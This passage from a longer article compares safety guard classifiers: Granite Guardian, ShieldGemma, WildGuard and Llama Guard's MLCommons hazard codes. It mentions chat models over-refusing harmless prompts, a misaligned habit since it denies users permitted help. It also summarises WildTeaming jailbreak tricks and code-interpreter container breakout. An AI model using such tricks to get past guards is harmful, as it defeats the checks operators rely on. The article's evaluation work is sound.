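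It removed 10 layers, retrained the model on 80% of the original training data, removed 2 more and retrained again. IBM calls the retraining "healing". The order matters. In an earlier experiment on Guardian 3.0, removing all 12 layers at once and then healing gave an AUC of 0.867 on harm benchmarks, against 0.884 for the two-step method. (AUC is the probability that the guard gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.)

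IBM pruned a finished guard, whereas Meta pruned its models before or while turning them into guards. The loss in performance from IBM's pruning is easier to measure because the 8B original is available for comparison. The pruned 5B guard, under its first name, had an F1 of 0.795 on harm benchmarks, against 0.80 for the 8B, and an average AUC of 0.84 on groundedness tests, against 0.86.

IBM then added new features, and version 3.2 had a slightly lower F1 of 0.784, according to IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*. Pruning made the guard slightly less accurate at detecting harm and reduced its accuracy on groundedness more, though IBM has said that it made the guard 1.4 times faster "without any loss in accuracy". In the comparison published with version 4.1, the 5B guard's balanced accuracy on groundedness was 0.665, against 0.709 for the 8B. On RAGTruth, one of the 11 datasets in that test,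 the 5B scored 0.630 and the 8B scored 0.768.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true "yes" cases the guard gets right and the share of true "no" cases it gets right. Random guessing scores 0.5, so a fall from 0.709 to 0.665 removes about a fifth of the guard's advantage over guessing.

Even a model with 5 billion parameters can be slow for live traffic. IBM recommends its larger guards for monitoring and spot checks, and suggests a separate 38-million-parameter classifier to detect hate, abuse and profanity where speed matters more.

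### From harm detection to general judging

Version 3.1 added a check for function calls (also called tool calls) to the harm and retrieval checks of version 3.0. In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video. The chat model labels the video's number "video_id" instead of "aweme_id", the name the software uses, so the call would fail. The guard flags the call even though nothing in it is harmful.

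Version 3.2 5B extended harm detection to whole conversations. It judges the last turn, and can flag a chat model for going along with a harmful request or for evading a question without giving a sufficient reason. IBM reports AUCs between 0.91 and 0.97 for these checks, but Mixtral 8x7B supplied the test's reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with another language model. The 5B guard also writes its confidence, such as "High", after the verdict. This is easier to use than a probability but much coarser, so an operator who wants to set a precise threshold still needs the token probabilities.

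With version 3.3, IBM began to describe the guard as a judge of whether text meets "specified criteria". Users could already write their own risk definitions for 3.0, but version 4.1 also handles requirements unrelated to risk. In one example, the guard checks whether every line of a poem starts with a capital letter, and it returns "no" because the fourth line does not.

A "yes" from the guard signals a problem when the criterion describes a harm, but means the text passes when the criterion describes a requirement. Software that uses both kinds of criteria therefore has to handle "yes" differently for each.

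IBM Research also advertises additional risk definitions in 4.1, but the model card lists fewer built-in criteria than IBM's documentation for 3.3. It leaves out evasiveness and going along with harmful requests, for instance. The definitions it does include are more detailed, which may be what IBM Research means.

All of these versions are officially for English only. Earlier ones did well on GuardBench, a benchmark that also covers four other European languages. IBM's Prasanna Sattigeri attributed this to the multilingual abilities of the underlying Granite model.

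### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Version 3.3 introduced the thinking mode. For each call, the operator chooses between it and a non-thinking mode, which gives only the verdict. In both modes, the model puts its "yes" or "no" between tags that software can find easily.

IBM demonstrates this with a document about Andy Warhol's film *Eat*. The document gives 16 July 1964 as the date of the first showing and 24 December 1922 as the birthday of Jonas Mekas, who showed it. The chat model's answer puts the showing in 1922. The guard's reasoning quotes the relevant sentences, identifies the date as Mekas's birthday and points out the exact words that are wrong. A reviewer could use this reasoning to correct the answer, which would not be possible with only a "yes".

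The extra reasoning does not generally make the verdicts more accurate. With thinking switched on, F1 on safety benchmarks fell from 0.81 to 0.79 for version 3.3 and from 0.79 to 0.78 for 4.1. Balanced accuracy on groundedness rose by only 0.004 in each case, and it fell on function calls. IBM also warns that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its verdict and may contain unsafe content. Thinking mode therefore seems most useful for cases a person will review, particularly groundedness checks.

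### Adapters for narrower jobs

IBM also publishes LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which change a model's behaviour without replacing its weights. The developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, two matrices with an inner dimension of 16 together contain 128,000 weights, less than 1% of the original 16 million.

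Some adapters give a guard a new task. IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5b Harm Correction LoRA* rewrites an answer that the guard has flagged and returns nothing if the answer was safe. IBM tested it on internal data with three large language models as judges, which chose the rewrite over the original in 95% of cases for general harm and 75% for unethical behaviour. IBM calls the adapter experimental, does not guarantee that its rewrites are safe and suggests running them through a guard again. IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B Factuality Correction LoRA* similarly rewrites answers that conflict with a reliable document.

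An adapter adjusts the weights of a particular model, so it generally works only with the model it was trained for. The harm-correction adapter is designed only for Guardian 3.2 5B, so an operator who depends on it cannot simply switch to Guardian 4.1.

Other adapters turn a chat model into a guard. IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* contains four for Granite 4.0 Micro. One, Guardian Core, does most of the checks of a standalone guard, including harm, retrieval and function calls. Another checks whether a scenario complies with a written policy and can output "Ambiguous" when the case is unclear. An operator who already uses Granite 4.0 Micro could load these adapters instead of keeping a second full model in memory. The drawback is that the guard and the chat model then share nearly all their weights, so they may miss the same problems.

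### What changed between 3.3 and 4.1

IBM published results for four releases on the same tests. The table shows F1 for the safety tests and balanced accuracy for the others, using non-thinking mode where there is a choice. The last column is IFEval Multi-Constraint, which tests whether a guard can tell if an answer follows several instructions at once, such as ending with a particular word.

| Release | Safety | Groundedness | Function calls | Several instructions |
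|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.709 | 0.64 | Not reported |
| Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.78 | 0.665 | 0.61 | Not reported |
| Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.81 | 0.761 | 0.74 | 0.458 |
| Guardian 4.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.760 | 0.79 | 0.844 |

The rise from 0.458 to 0.844 is more significant than it looks because version 3.3 did worse than guessing. A guard that didn't understand the instructions should score about 0.5. One possible explanation is that 3.3, which had learned mainly to answer "yes" when it found a problem, sometimes did so even when "yes" was supposed to mean that the answer followed the instructions.

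IBM also tested the ordinary Granite 4.1 8B chat model with a suitable prompt but no guard training. It scored 0.569, so most of the improvement came from the guard training rather than the newer base. Meta has not published this kind of comparison for Llama Guard. Guard training made less difference on InfoBench, another test of instruction checking, where the chat model scored 0.602 and Guardian 4.1 scored 0.706 with human labels.

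The same ability lets 4.1 choose the best of several answers from a chat model. On mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks, its choices scored 70.3 overall, compared with 68.7 for the best competing judge, a 27B model. Always choosing the best answer would have scored 81.5.

Safety performance, by contrast, fell slightly, from an F1 of 0.81 to 0.79. Because these scores are rounded, the actual drop could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03. IBM does not report the recall and false positive rate behind either score, so an operator cannot tell whether Granite Guardian 4.1 misses more harmful content or flags more harmless content.

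The fall is also uneven. Version 4.1 scored lower on BeaverTails (0.79, down from 0.84) and the Aegis safety test (0.83, down from 0.87), but higher on OpenAI's moderation set (0.83, up from 0.77) and on ToxicChat's real user messages (0.78, up from 0.76). IBM describes all the safety benchmarks as outside the training distribution, but Padhi and colleagues note that Aegis and BeaverTails take prompts from hh-rlhf, the source of Granite Guardian's own training examples. Version 4.1 may therefore have lost some of its advantage on familiar material while improving on less familiar messages. An operator whose traffic resembles ToxicChat could see better results.

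The earlier releases don't show a simple trade-off between safety performance and the number of jobs IBM gives the guard, since 3.3 improved on 3.1 in safety, groundedness and function calls together. Between 3.3 and 4.1, IBM also changed the base model and probably the mix of training data, and any of these changes could have caused the fall in safety performance.

The figures show that a release with several purposes can be an upgrade for one user and a slight downgrade for another. IBM calls 4.1 a direct replacement for 3.3. That is accurate for a company that checks function calls or its own formatting rules, but a company that only filters harmful messages has little reason to switch without testing 4.1 on its own traffic. Anyone who wants the higher published score on both safety and function calls would have to run both versions, with two 8B models in memory.

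## ShieldGemma and WildGuard: an image successor and a single release

A new version of Llama Guard or Granite Guardian usually does what the previous one did and more, so it can serve as a replacement. The first ShieldGemma classifies text, but ShieldGemma 2 classifies only images, so an operator who filters text can't upgrade to it. WildGuard has had only one version, but other developers have kept using its training data.

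### ShieldGemma 1: synthetic prompts, human labels

Google released the first ShieldGemma in July 2024 in three sizes, all fine-tuned from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2. Google had language models write most of the training examples, whereas Meta and IBM had started from prompts that Anthropic collected. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's method.

Google's Gemini model first listed harmful topics and subtopics, and kinds of text people ask chatbots to write, such as emails and tweets. A language model then wrote prompts from combinations of these. For example, the topic "chef", the subtopic "stereotype", the format "report" and the harm type "hate speech" produced a prompt in which a restaurant worker asks for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Google generated 50,000 prompts this way, plus 50,000 pairs of prompts and responses.

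It then added 20,000 variations. One model suggested how to make batches of examples more varied or more difficult, and another wrote new examples based on the suggestions. A further 14,000 examples came from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, bringing the total to 134,000.

Labelling all of these by hand would have been expensive, so Google picked 15,000. Like IBM, it favoured borderline cases, meaning those where an older Gemma model put the probability of a policy violation close to 0.5. It also kept a tenth of the cases the model was confident about, since the model could be wrong about those too. To avoid near-duplicates, Google grouped similar examples and drew from each group in turn.

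Three people labelled each of the 15,000 examples, and the majority decided the final label. Human labels were important because a model told to write a harmful prompt sometimes writes a harmless one. Google used 10,500 examples for training, to match the size of the first Llama Guard's training set, and 4,500 for testing.

Google tried to reduce bias by making copies of training examples that mentioned an identity, such as "male" or "Japanese". A language model replaced the identity with another of the same kind, people removed the bad rewrites, and each remaining copy kept the original label. Zeng, Liu and colleagues warn that swapping identities can still change the guard's classification.

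### How ShieldGemma calculates a score

ShieldGemma answers "Yes" if the text breaks a policy and "No" if it doesn't. Google's formula for the score has two adjustable settings:

score = (Y^(1/T) + α) ÷ (Y^(1/T) + N^(1/T) + 2α)

Here Y and N are the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token. With T = 1 and α = 0, which Google used for its published results, the score is Y ÷ (Y + N), much like Granite Guardian's. If Y is 0.6 and N is 0.2, the score is 0.75. Raising T to 2 lowers it to 0.63, and raising α to 0.1 instead lowers it to 0.70. Raising either setting pulls scores towards 0.5, so the guard appears less certain, but the more probable answer still scores higher.

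Google scored each harm type separately and used the highest score as the overall result. A message that scores 0.1 for hate speech and 0.7 for dangerous content therefore gets 0.7. Separate scores let an operator set a different threshold for each harm type, but they require one call per type.

The prompt also includes an instruction to explain the answer step by step after the "Yes" or "No", but Zeng, Liu and colleagues advise using only the score. This is because the model was fine-tuned for classification rather than conversation, and anything else it writes may be unsafe.

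### How much the larger sizes helped

The three sizes performed about equally well. The table shows their AUPRC on Google's own test set and on two public ones.

| Model | Google's prompts | Google's responses | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.887 | 0.802 | 0.887 | 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.894 | 0.817 | 0.907 | 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.883 | 0.806 | 0.886 | 0.811 |

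The 9B model did best on three of the four tests, and the 27B model was clearly ahead only on ToxicChat. On the two public sets, the larger models beat the 2B by an average of less than two points. Google concludes that the larger models generalise slightly better to unfamiliar harms and styles of text. For most operators, that would hardly justify running a model more than ten times the size. Operators seem to agree, since Google's *ShieldGemma Release* page on Hugging Face showed about 9,900 downloads a month for the 2B model, 800 for the 9B and 130 for the 27B.

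In Google's comparison with other guards, ShieldGemma 9B's average AUPRC on the two public sets was 10.8 points higher than the first Llama Guard's. The two guards had similar amounts of training data, but ShieldGemma's base model was newer and somewhat larger, which may explain part of the difference.

The 9B model's average F1 was also 4.3 points higher than WildGuard's, but the comparison somewhat favored ShieldGemma. Google calculated ShieldGemma's F1 at whichever threshold gave the best result on each test, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold before knowing the right answers. WildGuard got no such adjustment because Google treated it as giving only yes-or-no answers.

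In Mistral's 2026 tests, ShieldGemma 9B had an average F1 of 54.7% on text, compared with 84.9% for the two leading guards, according to The Decoder. In Google's earlier tests, its F1 had ranged from 69% to 83%. The choice of threshold could explain some of the gap, and so could the range of harms, since Google designed the text guard mainly for four types and Mistral's tests may include others.

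### ShieldGemma 2: a guard for images

Google announced ShieldGemma 2 on 12 March 2025, the same day as Gemma 3 (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025, *Safer and Multimodal*). It comes in one size, 4B, and checks an image against one written policy at a time. Google recommends it for filtering images that users upload to a chat model or that an image generator produces.

Google probably built ShieldGemma 2 on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* for version 2 names that model, and *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) also reports fine-tuning it. The text of Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card* on Hugging Face agrees, but the metadata at the top names the pretrained version. The discrepancy matters mainly to people who use metadata to trace which models descend from which.

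Synthetic images were one of the two main sources of training images. To make them, Google's generator wrote prompts that each combined a topic, a setting, a region and an artistic style. One prompt was for a Pointillist painting of a gunman firing into a crowded market in Marrakech. Google's Imagen models then turned the prompts into about 10,000 images for each of the three policies: sexually explicit content, dangerous content and violence.

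The real images came from WebLI, a Google collection of about 10 billion images and captions from the web. Google took a large random sample and ran a text safety classifier on the captions. It kept images whose captions had more than a 10% chance of breaking a policy in at least one category, then randomly chose 120,000 of them. The low cutoff presumably left many harmless images in the set, but an explicit photograph with an innocent caption would probably have been filtered out.

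Google also used the first ShieldGemma to find difficult cases. It generated image prompts that the text guard misclassified, using a much larger Gemini model's labels as the reference, and made images from them. Adding these images to the training data raised F1 from 91.3% to 93.7% for dangerous content and from 82.3% to 85.0% for violence, but made no difference for sexual content.

People had labelled the training data for version 1, but Gemini 2 Flash labelled the images for version 2. Google gave it the policies and a few worked examples, and had it break each decision into smaller questions. This saves money and makes it easier to add a policy, but ShieldGemma 2 may also have learned Gemini's mistakes. Google trained the guard to answer only "Yes" or "No" on half of the training data and to add a short reason on the other half, hoping this would improve its judgement.

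### How well the image guard works

Google compared ShieldGemma 2 with three models: LlavaGuard 7B, an open image guard; GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose OpenAI model; and Gemma 3 4B without guard training. The table shows F1 in percent on Google's test, which has about 500 synthetic images for each policy.

| Model | Sexual content | Dangerous content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 88.6 | 93.7 | 85.0 |
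| Gemma 3 4B | 82.5 | 84.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.3 | 91.0 | 57.3 |
| LlavaGuard 7B, Google's policies | 80.0 | 85.8 | 57.0 |
| LlavaGuard 7B, its own policies | 63.0 | 80.3 | 53.8 |

ShieldGemma 2 had the highest F1 for all three policies, beating its base model by an average of 6.8 points. GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard did poorly on violence because, although both caught every violent image, about 60% of the images they flagged were harmless under Google's policy.

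The test favours ShieldGemma 2, since the test images came from the same kind of pipeline as much of the guard's training data. Google also chose the best thresholds for ShieldGemma 2 and Gemma 3, although using plain "Yes" and "No" answers would have lowered ShieldGemma 2's score by only 0.8 points. The paper wrongly gives ShieldGemma 2's average PR-AUC as 89.1%, which is exactly the average of its three F1 scores. The model card wrongly gives LlavaGuard an F1 of 55.7% for dangerous content, instead of 80.3%.

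Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues also tested the models on 603 images from the public dataset UnsafeBench, relabelled to match Google's policies. On sexual content, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 64.2%, well below its score on Google's own test but above GPT-4o mini's 57.1%. Relabelling left few dangerous or violent images, so for those policies the researchers focused on false positives. ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4% of the images that did not break the violence policy, compared with 38% for GPT-4o mini and 43% for Gemma 3. For dangerous content, its false positive rate was 11%, against 8% and 6% for the other two, but it caught every dangerous image, while they caught 80%.

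ShieldGemma 2 classifies one image at a time and cannot handle conversations that mix text and images. It also isn't designed to detect harm that depends on combining a picture with words printed on it, so it could miss a hateful caption on a harmless photograph.

### The text guard is still on Gemma 2

An operator who wants to check both text and images with ShieldGemma has to run two models, and the text model is still built on a base model from 2024. The text model officially supports only English, according to Google's *ShieldGemma model card* for version 1. The numbering can be confusing because Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* page opens by describing a set of text classifiers built on Gemma 2, which are ShieldGemma version 1.

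A text guard on Gemma 3 would have been technically feasible. NVIDIA used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which Google also used for ShieldGemma 2, to build a guard that accepts text with an optional image.

Google has since released Gemma 4, but there is no sign of a ShieldGemma based on it. In August 2026, Google's *ShieldGemma* overview listed only the Gemma 2 text models and the Gemma 3 image model, and in late July, Google's *Gemma 4* collection on Hugging Face included no guard. Any later release could have simpler terms, because Gemma 4 uses the Apache 2.0 licence, while both ShieldGemma versions use Google's own Gemma licence.

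### WildGuard: three answers in one call

The Allen Institute for AI released WildGuard in June 2024, a month before the first ShieldGemma. It is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B-v0.3, a model from the French company Mistral. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, designed it to answer three questions about an exchange:

1. Is the user's request harmful?
2. Is the chat model's response a refusal?
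3. Is the response harmful?

WildGuard answers "yes" or "no" to each question in a single call. If the software supplies only the user's prompt, the last two answers are "N/A". WildGuard does not name the category of harm, so it is less informative than Llama Guard for an operator who treats weapons and self-harm differently.

The refusal question is mainly useful for testing chat models. Suppose a user asks, "How do I cut through the noise to find the truth?" and the chat model refuses it as a request to bypass security. An ordinary guard classifies the response as safe because it is harmless, even though the refusal is a mistake. To measure how often a chat model makes this mistake, a developer needs a classifier that detects refusals.

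Before WildGuard, few tools detected refusals well. Rao and colleagues tried using Llama Guard 2, counting unsafe responses as compliance and safe ones as refusals. This gave an F1 of 53.8% on their test, largely because a helpful answer to a harmless question is also safe and so was counted as a refusal. WildGuard scored 88.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92.4%.

### How the training set mixes ordinary and adversarial prompts

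WildGuard's training set, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 examples, about eight times as many as Google used for ShieldGemma. The table divides them by source.

| Source | Prompts alone | Prompts with responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ordinary | 13,537 | 17,986 | 31,523 |
| Synthetic, adversarial | 22,700 | 17,656 | 40,356 |
| Synthetic, with hard-to-classify responses | 1,167 | 2,334 | 3,501 |
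| Real users' prompts | 1,888 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Existing safety datasets | 9,491 | 0 | 9,491 |
| All sources | 48,783 | 37,976 | 86,759 |

The ordinary prompts ask for something directly. GPT-4 wrote harmful ones on specific topics, such as body shaming, and harmless ones that sound harmful, such as one asking how to "fire away" with questions in a debate.

Rao and colleagues made adversarial prompts with an existing method called WildTeaming. It starts with potentially harmful prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4 separates what each user wanted from the trick they used to get it, such as claiming to be writing a novel. The method then rewrites an ordinary prompt using two to seven of these tricks.

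The researchers rewrote harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. If every elaborate role-play in the training data had hidden a harmful request, the guard could have learned to flag role-play itself. With both kinds in the data, it has to classify prompts by the underlying request.

The researchers also collected responses for about half of the synthetic ordinary and adversarial examples. They sent each prompt to several chat models, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse, then used GPT-4's labels of the results to filter out mismatches. In a check of 500 examples, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 92% of the labels for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful responses. Some of the training labels for harmful responses are therefore probably wrong, though people also disagree about these.

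Fine-tuning WildGuard took about five hours on four GPUs. Creating its training data took more resources, and the Allen Institute, unlike Meta, released that data along with the model. Google describes ShieldGemma's synthetic data as internal.

### What WildGuard achieved in 2024

The researchers built a separate test set, WildGuardTest, with labels from three human annotators. On its adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 85.5%, compared with 81.6% for GPT-4 and 46.1% for Llama Guard 2. On responses across the whole set, its F1 was 75.4%, slightly behind GPT-4 (77.3%) and MD-Judge, another open guard (76.8%).

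In a simulated service, the researchers used WildGuard to filter both the prompts sent to Tulu 2, an open chat model, and the model's responses. Without a filter, 79.8% of 2,000 harmful adversarial prompts succeeded. WildGuard cut this to 2.4%, while Llama Guard 2 cut it only to 53.1%. With WildGuard, the refusal rate on 250 harmless adversarial prompts rose from zero to 0.4%, or one prompt.

These results probably overstate how well WildGuard handles unfamiliar attacks. The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, a dataset made with the same WildTeaming method as WildGuard's adversarial training prompts.

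Rao and colleagues also ran ablations, retraining the guard with one part of the training data removed at a time. Removing the synthetic adversarial examples lowered F1 on adversarial prompts from 85.5% to 77.1%. Removing the real users' prompts, only 2% of the data, lowered F1 on ToxicChat from 70.8% to 60.5%. ToxicChat also consists of real conversations, so the guard seems to learn something from even a small number of real examples that it doesn't learn from synthetic ones.

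The WildGuard paper also compares the model with separate models trained for each of its three tasks. On public response tests, WildGuard had an average F1 of 82.4%, against 76.4% for the single-task model. The paper concludes that combining the tasks also helps with prompts, but in its detailed results for the public prompt tests, the single-task model scored higher, averaging 87.0% against WildGuard's 86.1%.

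### Changing the base while keeping the data

The paper's appendix contains the most useful experiment for understanding guard versions. Rao and colleagues trained six base models on WildGuardTrain, including the two that Meta had used for the first two Llama Guards, which allows a comparison that Meta has not published. The table shows average F1 on the public tests.

| Base model | Training data | Prompts | Responses |
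|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Meta's (Llama Guard) | 74.4 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta's (Llama Guard 2) | 77.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | WildGuardTrain | 86.0 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | WildGuardTrain | 86.0 | 81.8 |
| Mistral 7B | WildGuardTrain | 86.1 | 82.4 |

The training data affected scores much more than the choice among the six base models. Keeping Llama 2 and replacing Meta's data with WildGuardTrain added 11.6 points on prompts and 16.7 on responses. With WildGuardTrain, moving from Llama 2 to Llama 3 made no difference on prompts and added 2.7 points on responses. Prompt scores varied by only about one point across all six bases.

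The experiment covered only six models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters and dating from 2024 or earlier, so a much newer base might make more difference. The tests use only English text, so the scores don't measure the abilities a guard gains from a base that understands other languages or images. WildGuardTrain also includes prompts from the training half of Aegis, one of the public tests, and WildGuardTrain's definition of harm may fit these tests better than Meta's does.

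### How the dataset outlived the model

There is no public sign of a second WildGuard as of early December 2026, so an operator who downloads WildGuard today gets a Mistral model from 2024. But other developers can train a newer base model on the old examples in WildGuardMix, the combined training and test data, as Meta and IBM do with their own labelled conversations.

PolyGuard, a guard model for 17 languages released in 2025, builds on WildGuardMix. Its developers translated the dataset, added real conversations in several languages and fine-tuned models including Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In effect, PolyGuard extends WildGuard's data to more languages and a newer base model under a different name. A 2026 recipe for distilling guard models also uses WildGuardMix.

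Someone looking only at the Allen Institute's releases would therefore miss these successors and might conclude that work on WildGuard had stopped. The developers of a derived guard have no obligation to make it a direct replacement, so operators have to check whether it uses the same questions and output format.

As with Llama Guard, reusing old data also carries over its weaknesses. WildGuardMix's jailbreak tricks come from conversations in 2024 or earlier, and many of its labels come from GPT-4.

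The test half is also still in use. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses the WildGuardTest prompts in a 2026 guard benchmark made with NVIDIA, which sells AI products and develops guards. A third of each guard's average F1 comes from WildGuardTest. Guards trained on WildGuardTrain have an advantage on this test because the same process produced the synthetic prompts in both halves.

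## Which hazard categories the guards use and how the MLCommons list was adopted

A guard learns from examples that people or other models have labelled using a list of harms, so the list largely determines which verdicts count as correct. Meta wrote its own list for the first Llama Guard, then switched four months later to one from the industry consortium MLCommons. Google, IBM and the Allen Institute kept their own lists.

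### Llama Guard's first six categories

Inan and colleagues wrote a new list of hazard categories in 2023 because there was "no one standard" to follow. They based it on risks that language model developers commonly consider, and they describe it as a sample rather than a complete list.

| Category | What the guard should flag |
|---|---|
| Violence & Hate | Help with or encouragement of violence; slurs and calls for discrimination |
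| Sexual Content | Erotic text; encouraging someone, who could be underage, to engage in specific sex acts |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | Help with crimes involving guns, explosives, or chemical or biological weapons |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | Help with illegally making, supplying or using drugs, alcohol, tobacco or cannabis |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | Encouragement or instructions; replies to someone at risk that lack links to health resources |
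| Criminal Planning | Help with other crimes, such as arson, kidnapping or theft |

Criminal Planning was a catch-all category, used only when a message fit none of the other five, yet it was the largest unsafe category in the training data. An operator could learn little from its code, because a phishing email and a kidnapping plan would both be labeled Criminal Planning. The list had no category for privacy, copyright or defamation.

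Inan and colleagues also note that guards are hard to compare when they use different category lists. Google's Perspective API, for instance, has no weapons category, so a test that includes weapons puts it at a disadvantage.

### How MLCommons made its list

MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium of companies and researchers, best known for its MLPerf speed tests for AI systems. In late 2023 it formed a working group to build a safety benchmark for chat models, and the group needed a list of hazards to test. According to *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a few of the paper's authors did most of the work on the list over ten weeks, with comments from the group's weekly meetings. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and more than 50 safety datasets, and interviewed 12 experts from civil society.

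A hazard qualified if it met at least one of three conditions: the harm was widely recognised as illegal around the world, it posed a heightened risk to society (as election misinformation does), or it posed a heightened risk to individuals (as leaks of private information do).

The resulting list had 13 categories. The benchmark had test prompts for seven of them: Violent Crimes, Non-Violent Crimes, Sex-Related Crimes, Child Sexual Exploitation, Indiscriminate Weapons, Suicide & Self-Harm, and Hate. MLCommons left the other six for a later version: Specialized Advice, Privacy, Intellectual Property, Elections, Defamation, and Sexual Content.

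The paper lists subcategories and exclusions for the seven tested categories and assigns overlapping cases to one category. For example, encouraging someone to create a chemical weapon falls under Indiscriminate Weapons, while encouraging them to use one falls under Violent Crimes. Hate covers contempt for people because of their religion, but not because they are teachers or trade unionists. The paper does not define the other six categories in this way, so anyone who adopted the full list in April 2024 needed another source for those definitions.

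Vidgen and colleagues also compared the seven tested categories with 17 other taxonomies, including Llama Guard's. They matched Indiscriminate Weapons to Llama Guard's Violence & Hate and Criminal Planning categories but not to its weapons category, even though that category's definition mentions chemical weapons and biological agents.

### Llama Guard as the benchmark's grader

MLCommons graded chat models by using the first Llama Guard to judge whether each answer was unsafe, and chose this guard partly because its weights are open. Llama Guard flagged 4.8% of the 560,170 answers MLCommons collected from 13 chat models.

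Three people then independently labelled 1,320 of the answers, with the majority deciding each label. Llama Guard had flagged half of this sample.

| Llama Guard's verdict | Unsafe according to people | Not unsafe according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (660 answers) | 358 | 302 |
| Safe (660 answers) | 88 | 572 |

The guard agreed with people on 70.4% of the sample, but nearly half of its flags were false positives. Vidgen and colleagues then adjusted for how rarely it had flagged anything in the full set. They reported an adjusted accuracy of 85.6%, though their formula gives 85.1%, and judged the guard good enough for v0.5.

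The calculation behind the adjusted figure also implies that about 15% of all the answers were unsafe and that Llama Guard caught only about one in six of them. A grader that called every answer safe would have been right 84.7% of the time. These estimates are rough, because the sample was balanced across models and hazards rather than random, but they suggest that Llama Guard was a poor grader for this benchmark. This may be partly because it had learned Meta's six categories, while the annotators followed MLCommons' guidelines.

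Using Llama Guard in this way was also somewhat circular, because Meta's guard graded chat models for the benchmark and Meta trained its next guard on the benchmark's categories. Brian Fuller and Davide Testuggine of Meta co-wrote both the Llama Guard paper and the v0.5 paper. A developer could also have raised a chat model's grade by training it to give responses that Llama Guard classified as safe, even when the classification was wrong.

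The process was only partly circular. MLCommons drew its categories from many sources, and the guard used for grading in v0.5 had not been trained on those categories. MLCommons tested the chat models without safety filters, and it excluded any model used to build Llama Guard from the reference models that set the grades. The circularity would have been worse if a later Llama Guard, trained on the MLCommons list, had become the only tool for measuring how well chat models follow that list.

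### From 11 categories to 14

Llama Guard 2 came out in the same month as the v0.5 paper, so Meta presumably worked from drafts. Meta adopted 11 of the 13 categories and left out Elections and Defamation. A guard needs current facts, and a way to check claims against them, to recognise a false claim about a polling place or a living person. Meta recommended combining the guard with other tools for this, such as a retrieval system.

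Three months later, Llama Guard 3 included both categories anyway. Meta warned that judging them may still require up-to-date knowledge, and so may judging Intellectual Property. Version 2 had included Intellectual Property without that warning. The Llama Guard 3 model card describes no new way of checking facts. Meta had apparently decided that a partial check was better than none, and it still recommended more complex systems for services where these hazards are especially important. Having a category for election misinformation therefore does not mean that version 3 can detect it reliably.

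Version 3 also added Code Interpreter Abuse, which is not on the MLCommons list. This category covers attempts to misuse a tool that runs code, for example by breaking out of the container that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Meta kept all 14 categories in version 4, although Code Interpreter Abuse applies only to text. Meta also kept the warning about current facts.

Meta's definitions can differ from those of MLCommons even where the category names match. The v0.5 definition of Hate covers age and pregnancy, but Llama Guard's list of protected characteristics includes neither. A message that demeans old people is therefore hate under v0.5 but not under a literal reading of Llama Guard's policy.

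### How the codes shifted

Adding Defamation changed what many of Llama Guard's category codes mean.

| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Violent Crimes | Violent Crimes |
| S2 | Non-Violent Crimes | Non-Violent Crimes |
| S3 | Sex-Related Crimes | Sex-Related Crimes |
| S4 | Child Sexual Exploitation | Child Sexual Exploitation |
| S5 | Specialized Advice | Defamation |
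| S6 | Privacy | Specialized Advice |
| S7 | Intellectual Property | Privacy |
| S8 | Indiscriminate Weapons | Intellectual Property |
| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate Weapons |
| S10 | Suicide & Self-Harm | Hate |
| S11 | Sexual Content | Suicide & Self-Harm |
| S12 | Not used | Sexual Content |
| S13 | Not used | Elections |
| S14 | Not used | Code Interpreter Abuse |

Meta inserted Defamation at S5, which raised the codes of the next seven categories by one. Adding it at the end would have left the old codes unchanged. The MLCommons v0.5 paper lists Indiscriminate Weapons fifth and Hate seventh, so the numbering did not come from MLCommons.

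Suppose an operator wrote software for Llama Guard 2 and then installs Llama Guard 3 without updating that software. Someone asks how to make nerve gas, and the guard correctly returns "unsafe" and S9. The software looks up S9 in its old category table and records the message as hate speech.

The consequences are worse if the software treats each category differently. A service built for version 2 might respond to S10 by showing a crisis helpline number. After the change, users who write racist abuse would see that number, while users who ask for help with suicide would trigger S11 and see the operator's notice about sexual content. An adult fiction site that ignores S11 because it allows sexual content would let encouragement of suicide through.

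The old table has no entry for S12, S13 or S14, so software that blocks only the codes it recognises will let sexual content through. Software that blocks everything marked "unsafe" will still work.

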